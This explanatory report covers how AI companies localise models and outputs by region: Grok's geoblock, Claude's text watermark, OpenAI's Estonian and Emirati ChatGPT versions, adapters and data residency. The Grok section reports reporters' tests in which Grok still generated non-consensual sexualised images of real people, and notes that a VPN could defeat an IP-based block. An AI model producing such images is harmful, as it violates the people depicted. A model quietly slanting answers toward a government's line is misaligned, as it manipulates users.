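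OpenAI's examples show how much such a delay can matter. In one, OpenAI asked ChatGPT what to buy to make an automatic flash work with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist and left the user to work out which parts were compatible. With memory, it named the user's camera, housing and lights and recommended a specific trigger. In another example, ChatGPT relied on an out-of-date memory and suggested takeaway restaurants in Singapore to someone who had gone home to California. OpenAI chose these examples to promote the new system, so they may not be typical, but the differences are as large as many people would expect from a change of model.

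Google introduced Gemini's memory of past chats in February 2025, and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reported that it also reached European users later than US users. Google turned it on by default, while OpenAI had made European users opt in. Both companies faced the same European laws, so those laws alone don't explain OpenAI's choice.

Google also began letting Europeans import memories from other assistants into Gemini. A user can paste in a summary of preferences from ChatGPT or upload a file of old chats. This works even though the two companies' models have entirely different weights, because the memories are stored as text.

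## Grok's regional image block and Claude's worldwide watermark

Privacy law probably delayed one of ChatGPT's features in Europe. Other laws apply to what a model produces, and two companies responded to such laws in 2026 without needing new weights. In January xAI stopped its chatbot Grok from generating one kind of image in places where such images are illegal. In August Anthropic began putting a hidden statistical watermark in Claude's text for customers worldwide, to comply with a European law.

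### What X blocked, and where

People can use Grok on the social network X, either by addressing its account in public posts or through a built-in chatbot. They can also use it through a separate website, Grok.com, and an app. The January 2026 restrictions covered only some of these options.

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photos of real people to show them undressed or in bikinis. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok-generated images. According to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), more than half showed people in "minimal attire" and 2% of the people appeared to be minors. On January 9, Grok's image generation on X was limited to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok entirely the next day, and Malaysia followed a day later.

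On January 14 X announced two further restrictions. The first was that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. The second was a geoblock, which disables a function for users who appear to be in a given country. It stopped people from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", both through the Grok account and in the chatbot inside X.

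The two rules overlap, and according to The Record's *Elon Musk's X says it will block Grok from making sexual images*, it was unclear what X had removed and what it had only geoblocked. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* interprets the rules to mean that X blocked altering photos worldwide, but blocked generating new images of real people only where the law forbids it. If so, a user in a country without such a law couldn't have the Grok account edit a photo of a colleague to show them in a bikini, but could still ask it for a new picture of a celebrity in one.

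X didn't name any countries or explain how it determines a user's location. A commentator at Quartz assumed that the limit depends on the user's IP address, but X could also use the account's country. A virtual private network would get around an IP address check but not an account check. An X spokesperson told WIRED that they understood the geoblock to cover "both its app and website", which could mean X's or Grok's.

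Elon Musk, who owns both businesses, described a similar policy for nudity. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* reported that Musk wrote that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults when the adult setting is on. He called this the de facto standard in America and said the rule would vary in other countries according to their laws.

### What reporters could still generate

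Journalists and researchers began testing the restrictions within a day. One of the first reports was the Associated Press article *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

| Version of Grok | X's announcement | Early tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X | No editing of real people into revealing clothing anywhere, and no new images of that kind where illegal | AI Forensics told WIRED that bikini images of women had become rare on X |
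| Chatbot inside X | No new images of that kind where illegal | Kurtenbach found that free users could still open an editing tool on X |
| Grok.com and the Grok app | No explicit mention | WIRED removed clothing from photos of two men on the website, in both the UK and the US |

The Associated Press also generated images of people in bikinis with a free account in California. In the UK, the Grok app asked a WIRED reporter for a year of birth and then undressed a man in a photo. Reporters at The Verge and Bellingcat got sexualised images in the UK too.

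Reuters ran the largest test. Nine of its reporters, in the US and the UK, gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. If the prompts were equally difficult, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. xAI didn't answer when Reuters asked whether it had changed anything between the two rounds.

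None of these tests measured the geoblock. Many used Grok.com, which X's statement did not clearly cover. The published Reuters figures combine two countries, and X never confirmed that the block applied in the UK. A proper test would send the same photos and requests to Grok on X many times, using the same kind of account, from one country where the block applies and one where it doesn't. Since X kept its list of blocked countries private, an outsider couldn't be sure which countries to choose.

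Reports from testers and users hint that the restrictions are filters around the model rather than changes to its weights. Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher at AI Forensics, could generate nudity on Grok.com in ways that no longer worked on X. If both used the same image model, X must have added the restriction outside it. On a pornography forum, one user complained that Grok now moderated everything across four accounts in the UK, and another that nothing had worked for the last two hours. A filter can change that quickly, while retraining a model normally takes longer. The Verge found that Grok might refuse a bikini but accept "revealing summerwear", which would be typical of a filter that looks for certain words. But training a model to refuse can leave the same kind of gap, and xAI has not published how its restrictions work.

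Reuters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. Their developers had less need for a geoblock because their ordinary rules already excluded these images.

### What regulators did next

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12, two days before the new restrictions. Ofcom accepted a local solution in principle. Its announcement, reproduced in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), noted that the UK's Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and doesn't require platforms to restrict what people see elsewhere. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

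According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, Ofcom determined on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, which left X as the target. Two weeks later Ofcom announced that its researchers would audit X and Grok on X by testing them with accounts and devices it controlled. In October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, and the case remained open.

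The European Commission opened its own investigation into X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It had reached no outcome by early December. In a commentary that month, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) pointed out that X had filed three annual risk reports under the Act without assessing Grok in any of them. She argued that Grok is either part of X or a related system and should have been in the reports.

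Other critics objected to the geoblock itself. The head of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre called it a continuation of X's strategy "to exploit women and children in other jurisdictions", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X’s Grok restrictions ‘a smokescreen’* (2026). The block also gave only limited protection to people in the countries where it applied, because someone abroad could generate an image of a woman in Dublin and send it to her neighbours. In June, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

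On December 2, 2026, the EU banned AI systems that generate such images without consent. Providers can still offer an image generator there if it has adequate technical safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Both can work entirely in the serving stack, so xAI could in principle comply only in Europe while using the same weights everywhere. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

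### Little evidence on text filters

The evidence that Western chatbots filter text differently from country to country is thin and mostly old. In the best-known example, Google began making Gemini decline many election questions in March 2024, ahead of India's general election, and also applied the restriction in the United States and elsewhere. Microsoft's Copilot refused many election questions that year too. But refusals in several countries don't prove that the filters differed between them, and they are weak evidence of how either product behaves in late 2026.

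A fair comparison would use the same language in both countries, since Wang and Suresh found that language alone can change the answers. Filters in Chinese services are much better documented. OpenAI plans to tell users of localised versions of ChatGPT when it has removed content because of local law, which would make such filtering easier to detect.

### Europe's duty to mark AI text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, and applies where marking is technically feasible. Providers had until December 2 to make older models comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

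A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and companies that follow it are presumed to meet the standard. Anthropic signed it in July along with about 190 others. New Claude models have carried the watermark from launch, and Anthropic has since added it to older ones. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises the marks wherever it offers Claude, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

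Claude marks an image file by attaching a signed note to its metadata, which a screenshot does not preserve. Plain text is harder to mark because it has no metadata, and the mark has to be in the choice of words.

### How a secret key steers word choice

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) illustrates the method with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Claude normally makes such a choice using a random number, but the watermark uses a secret key and the last few words instead.

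Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

1. The model uses its weights to compute the probabilities for the next word. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" each get 50%.
2. The software feeds the secret key and the preceding words into a formula that gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. Without the key, the scores look like coin tosses. Here "overcast" gets 1 and "grey" gets 0.
3. The software draws two candidates using the model's probabilities. It draws "overcast" twice 25% of the time, "grey" twice 25% of the time, and one of each 50% of the time.
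4. If the two candidates differ, the one with the higher score wins. If their scores are equal, the software picks one at random.

"Overcast" now has a 75% chance of appearing, although the model still gave it 50%. The watermark changed only the sampling step, so the weights did the same calculation they would have done without it.

After different preceding words, the formula might give "grey" the 1 and "overcast" the 0, and "grey" would then have the 75% chance. Over many sentences these effects cancel out, and each word appears about half the time. The method also won't introduce strange vocabulary, because a word like "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "grey", has almost no chance of being one of the two candidates.

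To check a text, someone with the key recalculates the score of every word. In text without the watermark, about half the words score 1. In watermarked text made up of choices like the one above, the share is 62.5%, the average of two equally common cases. When the two candidates have equal scores, the chosen word scores 1 in 50% of cases, and when their scores differ, it scores 1 in 75% of cases.

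This small difference becomes detectable in longer texts. In 400 such choices, a watermarked text would have about 250 words that score 1, compared with 200 in ordinary text. Ordinary text would reach 250 by chance less than once in a million texts. In 16 choices, a watermarked text would be expected to have 10 such words and ordinary text 8, but ordinary text would reach 10 or more about 23% of the time. The published method strengthens the signal by holding several rounds of this contest for each word, but short passages are still hard to identify.

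The watermark has no effect where only one word fits. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only good continuation is "Mathematica", so both candidates would be the same and the key could not change the choice. Much computer code is similarly predictable. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in someone's essay, nearly all the words are the writer's own, and the watermark may be too faint to detect.

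Anthropic describes the watermark as applied "at the model level", meaning that it is present whichever Claude product the text comes from, not necessarily that the weights changed. For several older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the company warns that the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or two related settings, all of which control sampling. Anthropic also added the watermark to these models under their existing names, so the watermark can't be in the weights if the company kept to its rule of fixed weights for each model ID.

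### Why Anthropic didn't limit it to Europe

The watermark works during sampling, so Anthropic could run one set of weights and turn the watermark on only for European users. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, asked why it hadn't. Anthropic says it is marking text globally at launch because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", and that it will continue to evaluate other approaches.

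A reader answered Raschka more fully, arguing that Anthropic falls under the AI Act because it offers Claude on the EU market and because people may use its output there. Anthropic can't know where Claude's text will end up, the reader said, so the only reliable way to comply is to mark everything. Raschka thought this too strict and argued that, by the same logic, a drug maker couldn't sell a medicine in the United States because someone might export it to Europe, where regulators haven't approved it. Raschka thought the exporter should be liable instead.

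The analogy fairly criticizes how the law might assign responsibility, but it doesn't remove the practical difficulty. A consultant in Chicago can ask Claude for a report and email it to Madrid. A developer in Ohio can build a travel app on Claude's API, and a tourist in Lyon can use it. In the second case, Anthropic may see only requests from the developer's server. It could use the customer's billing address to decide when to add the watermark, but then people in Europe would read some unmarked text.

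The reader's answer goes further than Anthropic does, though. The company is still looking for a regional method, which it would have little reason to do if it believed the law required marking everywhere. It seems to consider a worldwide watermark the safest option for now.

Anthropic also reports that the watermark has a negligible effect on speed, doesn't increase the price and had no effect on quality in internal tests. When Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers, their ratings didn't differ significantly from other users' ratings. The watermark has lost Anthropic some goodwill among writers who use Claude only for proofreading, because they worry that their own work will look machine-made. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, users can't turn the watermark off.

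### What OpenAI and Google chose

Google has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. It started two years before Article 50's duty to mark text took effect.

OpenAI signed the same code as Anthropic but had not started watermarking ChatGPT's text by August 2026. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's New AI Watermark Arrives as EU Fines for Non-Compliance Reach €15M* (2026) attributes this to concerns about false positives and competitive risk. OpenAI was then mainly marking images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. Both articles predate the December deadline for older models.

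The three companies therefore differed more from one another than any of them was known to differ between countries. In late August, users in both Brazil and Belgium could have received watermarked text from a new Claude model and unmarked text from ChatGPT.

### What makes a company localise a rule

A company has more reason to limit a rule to certain regions when the rule restricts something customers value. Image generation was a paid feature on X, and Musk wanted Grok to follow looser American standards where the law allowed. OpenAI likewise withheld ChatGPT's new memory from Europe but kept offering it elsewhere. But few of Anthropic's customers outside Europe would pay more for text without an invisible watermark, so exempting customers there would bring in little money.

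It also matters whether the company can identify the place where the law applies. The Online Safety Act covers what people in the UK see, and X can usually tell roughly where a user is. The AI Act covers text that people may copy and publish anywhere. The distinction is imperfect, because images spread as easily as text. If X blocks people in the UK from generating an image but shows them the same image when an American posts it, the geoblock hasn't solved the problem Ofcom is investigating.

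Large fines make over-compliance more attractive when a company is unsure where a user is. The British law and both European rules allow penalties based on a company's worldwide revenue, so a mistake in one region can cost far more than the company earns there.

Pressure from many governments at once can have the same effect. By mid-January, officials in the United States, Australia, Brazil, Canada, India and several other places, and at the European Commission, had condemned X or Grok or begun investigations. X stopped the Grok account from editing photos anywhere rather than geoblocking the feature in each of these places, even though it was willing to localise the rule on generating new images.

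Anthropic may yet restrict its watermark to certain regions. If it finds a dependable way to do so, Claude could produce marked text in Paris and unmarked text in Dallas from identical weights. Regulators and researchers with access to Anthropic's detector could see the difference in a long enough sample.

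## ChatGPT versions adapted for Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

xAI and Anthropic could respond to local laws by changing the software around their models. OpenAI may have gone further. On February 6, 2026, it announced that it was piloting a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia. The same day, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working on a fine-tuned ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model some further training for a narrower purpose, which changes its weights or adds new ones. If Semafor's account is right, this is the most direct reported case of a leading American company changing a model for one country.

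### OpenAI's rules on localisation

In May 2025, OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme, which offered to help governments build data centres and provide their citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). The UAE became the first partner later that month. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, it would also be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but nationwide access doesn't require an Emirati version.

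The February statement, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), explains why the company planned to adapt one global model to local needs. Few countries can develop a frontier model themselves, and governments had told OpenAI that they wanted more than a translated product. The Estonian version is part of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's edition for education, and incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI was also exploring pilots with other countries, which it didn't name.

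The statement also includes limits from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. Some of these limits apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI won't allow its models to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", undermining people's autonomy or eroding their participation in civic life.

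OpenAI makes further commitments for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. Localisation can change their language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the company must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing that information. OpenAI must also identify anything it adds.

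Under these rules, a localised ChatGPT could explain the Soviet occupation of Estonia in simpler Estonian, using terms from the school curriculum, but it couldn't omit well-documented facts that a ministry found awkward.

But the consumer commitments may not bind either project. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) only encourages administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow these commitments, because they "may not make sense in all cases". Schools and universities get ChatGPT Edu through such subscriptions, and a government version would presumably work similarly. The Estonian pilot, the only example in OpenAI's statement, could therefore fall outside some of the rules listed beneath it.

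Under the Model Spec, localisation can't override OpenAI's binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance", an exception that the February statement mentions less directly. An answer that omits one side of an argument because of a local law changes the balance of facts, even if it comes with a notice that something is missing.

### What Semafor reported about the Emirates

Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was developing the Emirati version with G42, an AI conglomerate. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. People familiar with the project told Semafor that this version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions.

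OpenAI officials told Semafor that the fine-tuned version was for the UAE's government. The evidence for the claim about politics is weaker. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This describes what the customer wanted while the two sides were still working out the details. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* repeated the claim but credited Semafor, so it isn't independent confirmation.

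People in the UAE would also keep access to the global ChatGPT, which would work much as it does elsewhere except where Emirati law prohibits content. In those cases, OpenAI planned to adapt ChatGPT and tell users when they had triggered a restriction. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a user who asked about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might get a message explaining that the request violates local law.

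The UAE could therefore have two versions of ChatGPT at once. A civil servant might use the government's version at work and the global one at home, and get different answers. Anyone comparing ChatGPT's answers in the UAE with those in another country would need to know which version produced each answer.

### What had come out by December 2026

The Estonian pilot was running by February 2026. OpenAI has not announced a release of the Emirati government version that Semafor described. The customised ChatGPT for citizens that OpenAI offered to partner countries in 2025 has not appeared in the UAE either.

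A related model, Seraj, did launch, on July 2 according to an Arabic report by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. Inception42, a G42 company, worked with Microsoft to develop it as an Arabic-focused model for governments and businesses. According to Zawya's *Inception42 launches ‘Seraj’, a gamechanger in advancing Arabic AI*, the developers started with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave it "mid-training", which usually means a stage between a model's main training run and its post-training. They used selected Arabic material covering language, culture, specialised business content and "safety scenarios", so this training may have affected what Seraj refuses to answer as well as how well it writes Arabic.

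Like the project in Semafor's report, Seraj involves G42, an OpenAI model, Arabic and government customers. But its launch announcement names Microsoft as the partner and doesn't mention ChatGPT or a political line. Seraj might be a separate project or a product of the same effort under another name. Either way, it is clear evidence that an OpenAI model with extra training for one region is on sale.

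In November 2026 OpenAI signed four agreements with organisations in Abu Dhabi, but none of the reports on them mentions an adapted ChatGPT. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* describes an agreement for the state oil company ADNOC to use "OpenAI's GPT models", running on processors in the UAE. The investment company Mubadala signed another agreement. Under a five-year agreement, Inception42 and OpenAI will promote the use of AI in government, business and education. Inception42 will contribute consulting and AI expertise, which could include adapting models, though the announced terms don't require that.

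The remaining agreement, with the Abu Dhabi government, covers converting regulations into a form AI systems can read. Officials can then use AI to check permit and certificate applications, and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports that only one pilot exists so far, for food imports. OpenAI's regional policy lead, interviewed in WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), discussed computing power, worker training and energy but did not mention a special version of ChatGPT.

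OpenAI's expansion in Brazil that August was a commercial launch. OpenAI (2026) announced a team in São Paulo to work with local businesses, developers and public institutions. Brazil is one of ChatGPT's three largest markets by weekly users, but the company presented the launch as a way to expand use of its existing technology. As far as the public record shows, neither the Brazilian launch nor the new agreements in Abu Dhabi included a national model.

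### Three ways to adapt a model

A company can adapt a model to a country by giving it local instructions and documents, attaching an adapter, or training the whole model further.

One way to adapt ChatGPT to a country is to write a system prompt for it and add relevant local documents to the model's input. Suppose an Estonian student asks for help with a quadratic equation. The software searches a collection of curriculum documents for the passage on quadratics for that school year, then places it before the student's question, along with an instruction to give hints before the full solution. The model computes its answer from all this text, using the same weights as it would for a student in Texas. Abu Dhabi's machine-readable regulations could be added to the input in the same way.

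The company can change the prompt's instructions in minutes and reuse them with its next model. But processing the added text with every request costs money, and the model may fail to follow an instruction or stop following it when a user argues. A prompt is also a poor way to teach the model a dialect it can barely use.

**An adapter.** The model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. The best-known kind of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, represents a change to such a matrix as the product of two much thinner ones:

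W' = W + BA

Here W is the original matrix, B and A are the thin matrices, and W' is the matrix the adapted model effectively uses. (In practice developers usually also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor.) Suppose W has three rows and three columns, B is a single column containing 1, 2 and 0, and A is a single row containing 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Multiplying B by A gives these changes to W:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
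|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Row 2 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six numbers can specify nine changes here because every row of changes is a multiple of A, which makes this a change of rank 1. At rank 16, each row is a mixture of 16 patterns like A, so the changes can vary much more.

The reduction is far greater in a large model. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67.1 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the adapter adds 262,144, about 0.4% of the number in the original matrix.

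Developers usually start with B set to zero, so that W' equals W and the model behaves as it did before the adapter was added. They then train the model on examples of the answers they want, such as good replies in Emirati Arabic. After each batch of examples, the training software adjusts A and B slightly to make those answers more likely, but does not change W.

When the adapted model is running, the server can keep W and BA separate. It passes the input through W, passes the same input through A and then B, and adds the two results. One server can therefore apply the adapter to a request from an Emirati ministry and skip it for the next request, from a bank in London. Alternatively, the company can add BA to W once and save the result as a new file. The answers would be the same apart from rounding, but the ministry's servers would then load different weights from the bank's.

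An adapter is small but can have a large effect on behaviour. The original model may already be able to write in a dialect or decline a question, so the adapter only has to make it do so more often. Albergotti's source at OpenAI similarly said that subtle tweaks help a model make better use of the dialect samples in its original training data.

In **full post-training**, the company continues training the model and lets all its weights change. In the example above, training could adjust each of the 67.1 million numbers independently. This gives the developers the most freedom to change what the model knows and how it behaves, but it produces a second full-size model, with all the costs of a separate version. The company keeps the original weights, but users of the new version don't get them.

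Adapters and full post-training are also tied to the model they started from, so when a better model comes out, the company has to repeat the work or leave the country on the older version. This can happen quickly, as it did with Seraj. OpenAI says it removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, more than four months before Seraj launched.

### Which method each version uses

Users get exactly the original weights only if the model is adapted through a system prompt and local documents. An adapter adds new weights to the original ones, while full post-training replaces the originals. The public accounts don't always make clear which method OpenAI or its partners chose.

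| Version | What the sources describe | Different weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian student pilot | Local curricula and teaching methods | Unclear |
| Emirati government version | Fine-tuning that adds "new layers" | Yes, if Semafor is right |
| Global ChatGPT in the UAE | Restrictions under local law, with notices | Not necessarily |
| Seraj | Mid-training of GPT-4.1 on Arabic material | Yes, under its own name |

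OpenAI's description of the Estonian pilot fits any of the three methods. A system prompt with curriculum documents is the simplest explanation, since teaching methods are easy to express as instructions and a curriculum is already a set of documents. But OpenAI could also have trained the model to act more like a tutor.

Albergotti, reporting on the version for the Emirates, wrote that OpenAI doesn't retrain its models for local markets, because that would cost too much, and instead "adds new layers" through post-training. Literally, this means that OpenAI inserts extra stages of computation into the model, but the phrase could also loosely describe an adapter or be a metaphor for another round of ordinary post-training. "Retrain" here probably means repeating the whole main training run, so OpenAI may still change the original weights. In each case, the government version would use weights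 that users of the global ChatGPT don't get.

Mid-training normally changes a model's existing weights, but developers can also do it with an adapter. The Seraj announcement doesn't specify which method was used.

None of this contradicts the claim that each model name has one set of weights. Seraj has its own name, and OpenAI could give an Emirati version its own model ID. Using an existing ID for the Emirati weights would contradict the claim, but there is no evidence that OpenAI has done so.

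### Would the monarchy's line break OpenAI's rules?

Suppose someone in Abu Dhabi asks whether the UAE should allow political parties. A balanced answer in Emirati Arabic would satisfy OpenAI's rules. If a law banned part of that answer, ChatGPT could omit that part and say so. But if it gave only the arguments for the present system, as though there were no others, it would be favoring the monarchy's position over balance.

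OpenAI's rules prohibit the one-sided answer in the consumer version of ChatGPT. The February statement rules out localisation that changes the balance of facts. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI published the following month, describes a commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in products like ChatGPT. That commitment mentions only system messages, so it wouldn't cover an adapter trained to favour the monarchy. The February statement would cover it, because it applies to localisation by any method.

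The legal exception would justify such an answer only if a law required it, not if a government merely had a political preference for it. Even if a law did require it, the Model Spec requires the model to avoid undermining people's ability to form informed opinions, and to identify whatever OpenAI has removed or added.

OpenAI's rules are less clear about whether a localised ChatGPT may refuse to discuss a topic. The principle that no topic is off limits is a guideline, OpenAI's weakest kind of rule, and the ban on overriding rules through localisation covers only stronger ones. Read narrowly, this would let a localised ChatGPT avoid the subject of political parties. But under a separate principle against having an agenda, OpenAI lists refusal to discuss controversial topics as a possible form of steering. In one of its examples of a bad answer, the model responds to a question about Tiananmen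 Square by saying the subject is beyond its scope.

It is less clear whether the government version could follow the monarchy's line. The main argument that it could is that OpenAI gives organisations much more freedom than it allows itself in consumer products. Objectivity is a default that explicit instructions can override. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks for the model's opinion, and it argues against the policy without mentioning the instruction. OpenAI accepts this answer but notes that some deliberate deception would violate its usage policies.

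A government could argue that its chatbot should present official policy, just as a company's chatbot presents company policy. This is reasonable for a tool that drafts a ministry's press releases. OpenAI's rule against targeted political manipulation wouldn't necessarily prohibit this, because the rule allows persuasive material written for a broad audience.

The opposing argument rests on the limits that apply everywhere. A chatbot that quietly slants its answers for a whole civil service, or for everyone who uses a public service, could amount to large-scale manipulation. Its users might not know that anyone had changed it and might depend on it for their work. A state also has powers over them that an ordinary company doesn't have over its customers. The Decoder adds that AI-generated text reaches every part of society, so even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects.

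Whether OpenAI's rules would allow a version that promotes a government's views depends on where advocacy becomes manipulation, which the rules don't define precisely. They would probably allow a version that openly presented the government's position and gave other views when asked. Presenting the monarchy's line as neutral fact to a large number of people would be very hard to reconcile with the ban on scaled manipulation, even if the customer was a government.

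In response to concerns about organisations' custom versions, OpenAI says users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. Keeping the global ChatGPT available in the UAE fits this approach, but it helps only people who think to compare the two versions, and only if Emirati law does not restrict the global version's answers.

OpenAI had a financial reason to please its partner by accepting a political line. Albergotti reported that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, had bought OpenAI shares the previous October, and that the UAE might be important to Sam Altman's efforts to raise another $50 billion. But OpenAI also risked bad press if it censored ChatGPT, and Albergotti expected governments to find AI models harder to control than social media. The models' answers are somewhat unpredictable, users can sometimes get around their restrictions with prompts,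 and dissidents can run open-weight models on their own devices.

OpenAI also writes and interprets the rules itself. It acknowledges that its released models don't yet follow the Model Spec fully, and it revises the document regularly. OpenAI didn't mention localisation in the changes it listed for the August 2026 revision.

If the government version appears, people with access to both could compare it with the global ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* provides suitable measures. One is "asymmetric coverage", in which a model emphasises one legitimate view and omits others although the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer. Another is refusing a political question without a valid reason. Testers could repeatedly ask both versions the same questions in Arabic about the monarchy, elections and the press, and count how often each fault occurred. If the government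 version showed these faults much more often, it would differ from the global version in more than language or tone.

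## In-country data centres and sovereign clouds

If an organisation in Abu Dhabi must have its data processed in the United Arab Emirates, it can use only models that a provider has installed on chips there. Providers often install fewer models there than they sell elsewhere, or older ones. The organisation may therefore end up with different weights from one in London, even if nobody adapts ChatGPT for the Emirates.

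### Storing data and processing it

Data residency guarantees that stored customer content stays in a chosen region. Inference residency guarantees that the model also runs on processors in that region. With only data residency, a company in Tokyo could store its chats in Japan while a model running in Texas writes the answers. Storage doesn't involve the weights, so it is mainly inference residency that limits the choice of model.

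OpenAI offers guarantees of both in-region storage and in-region inference to eligible organisations on its ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu plans. As of late November 2026, they could store content in ten regions but could keep inference only in the United States, the United Arab Emirates or Europe. Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK had storage only. "Europe" means the European Economic Area plus Switzerland (31 countries), so a German customer's request could run in Norway or Spain.

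OpenAI expanded local data storage before local inference. When it began offering storage in all ten regions, only the United States had inference residency, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*. Emirati customers could then keep their content in Microsoft's data centres in the country, as Middle East AI News' *OpenAI offers UAE data residency for enterprise customers* reported, but the model still ran abroad.

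Even a customer with both guarantees has some work done elsewhere. Suppose a hospital administrator in Abu Dhabi uploads a PDF and asks ChatGPT to compare it with current guidance on the web:

1. OpenAI checks the login and routes the request, possibly outside the Emirates.
2. Software on ordinary processors, which may also be abroad, extracts the text from the PDF.
3. The model reads the text and writes a search query, using graphics chips in the Emirates.
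4. An outside search company receives the query and handles it under its own terms.
5. The model writes the answer in the Emirates, and OpenAI stores the conversation, the file and their backups there. Billing details and workspace settings may be stored elsewhere.

OpenAI's guarantee therefore covers the steps that use the weights, but not everything that happens to the administrator's question.

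### The Emirati list from August to November 2026

OpenAI's list of models for the Emirates changed twice in three months:

| Date | Newest models with inference in the UAE | Newest models sold elsewhere | Missing in the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 31 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6 family | Image generation, improved memory, ChatGPT Work, GPT-Live |
| October 30 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 generation | The same four |
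| November 26 | GPT-5.6 family | GPT-6.2 | Improved memory, GPT-Live, workspace agents, Dots |

In August, OpenAI's API was also restricted to GPT-5.2 when it ran in the Emirates. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* noted at the launch that customers who chose this option couldn't use the GPT-5.6 family. Microsoft's catalogue dates GPT-5.2 to December 11, 2025, so by the end of August the only model on offer was almost nine months old. OpenAI had since released GPT-5.3, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6.

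The gap then narrowed to about three and a half months. The newest model on OpenAI's October list was GPT-5.6 Luna, and AWS's *GPT-5.6 Luna* gives July 13 as its launch date on Amazon Bedrock. By late November the gap had widened to about four and a half months. OpenAI had added the rest of the GPT-5.6 family in the Emirates but had also released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 elsewhere.

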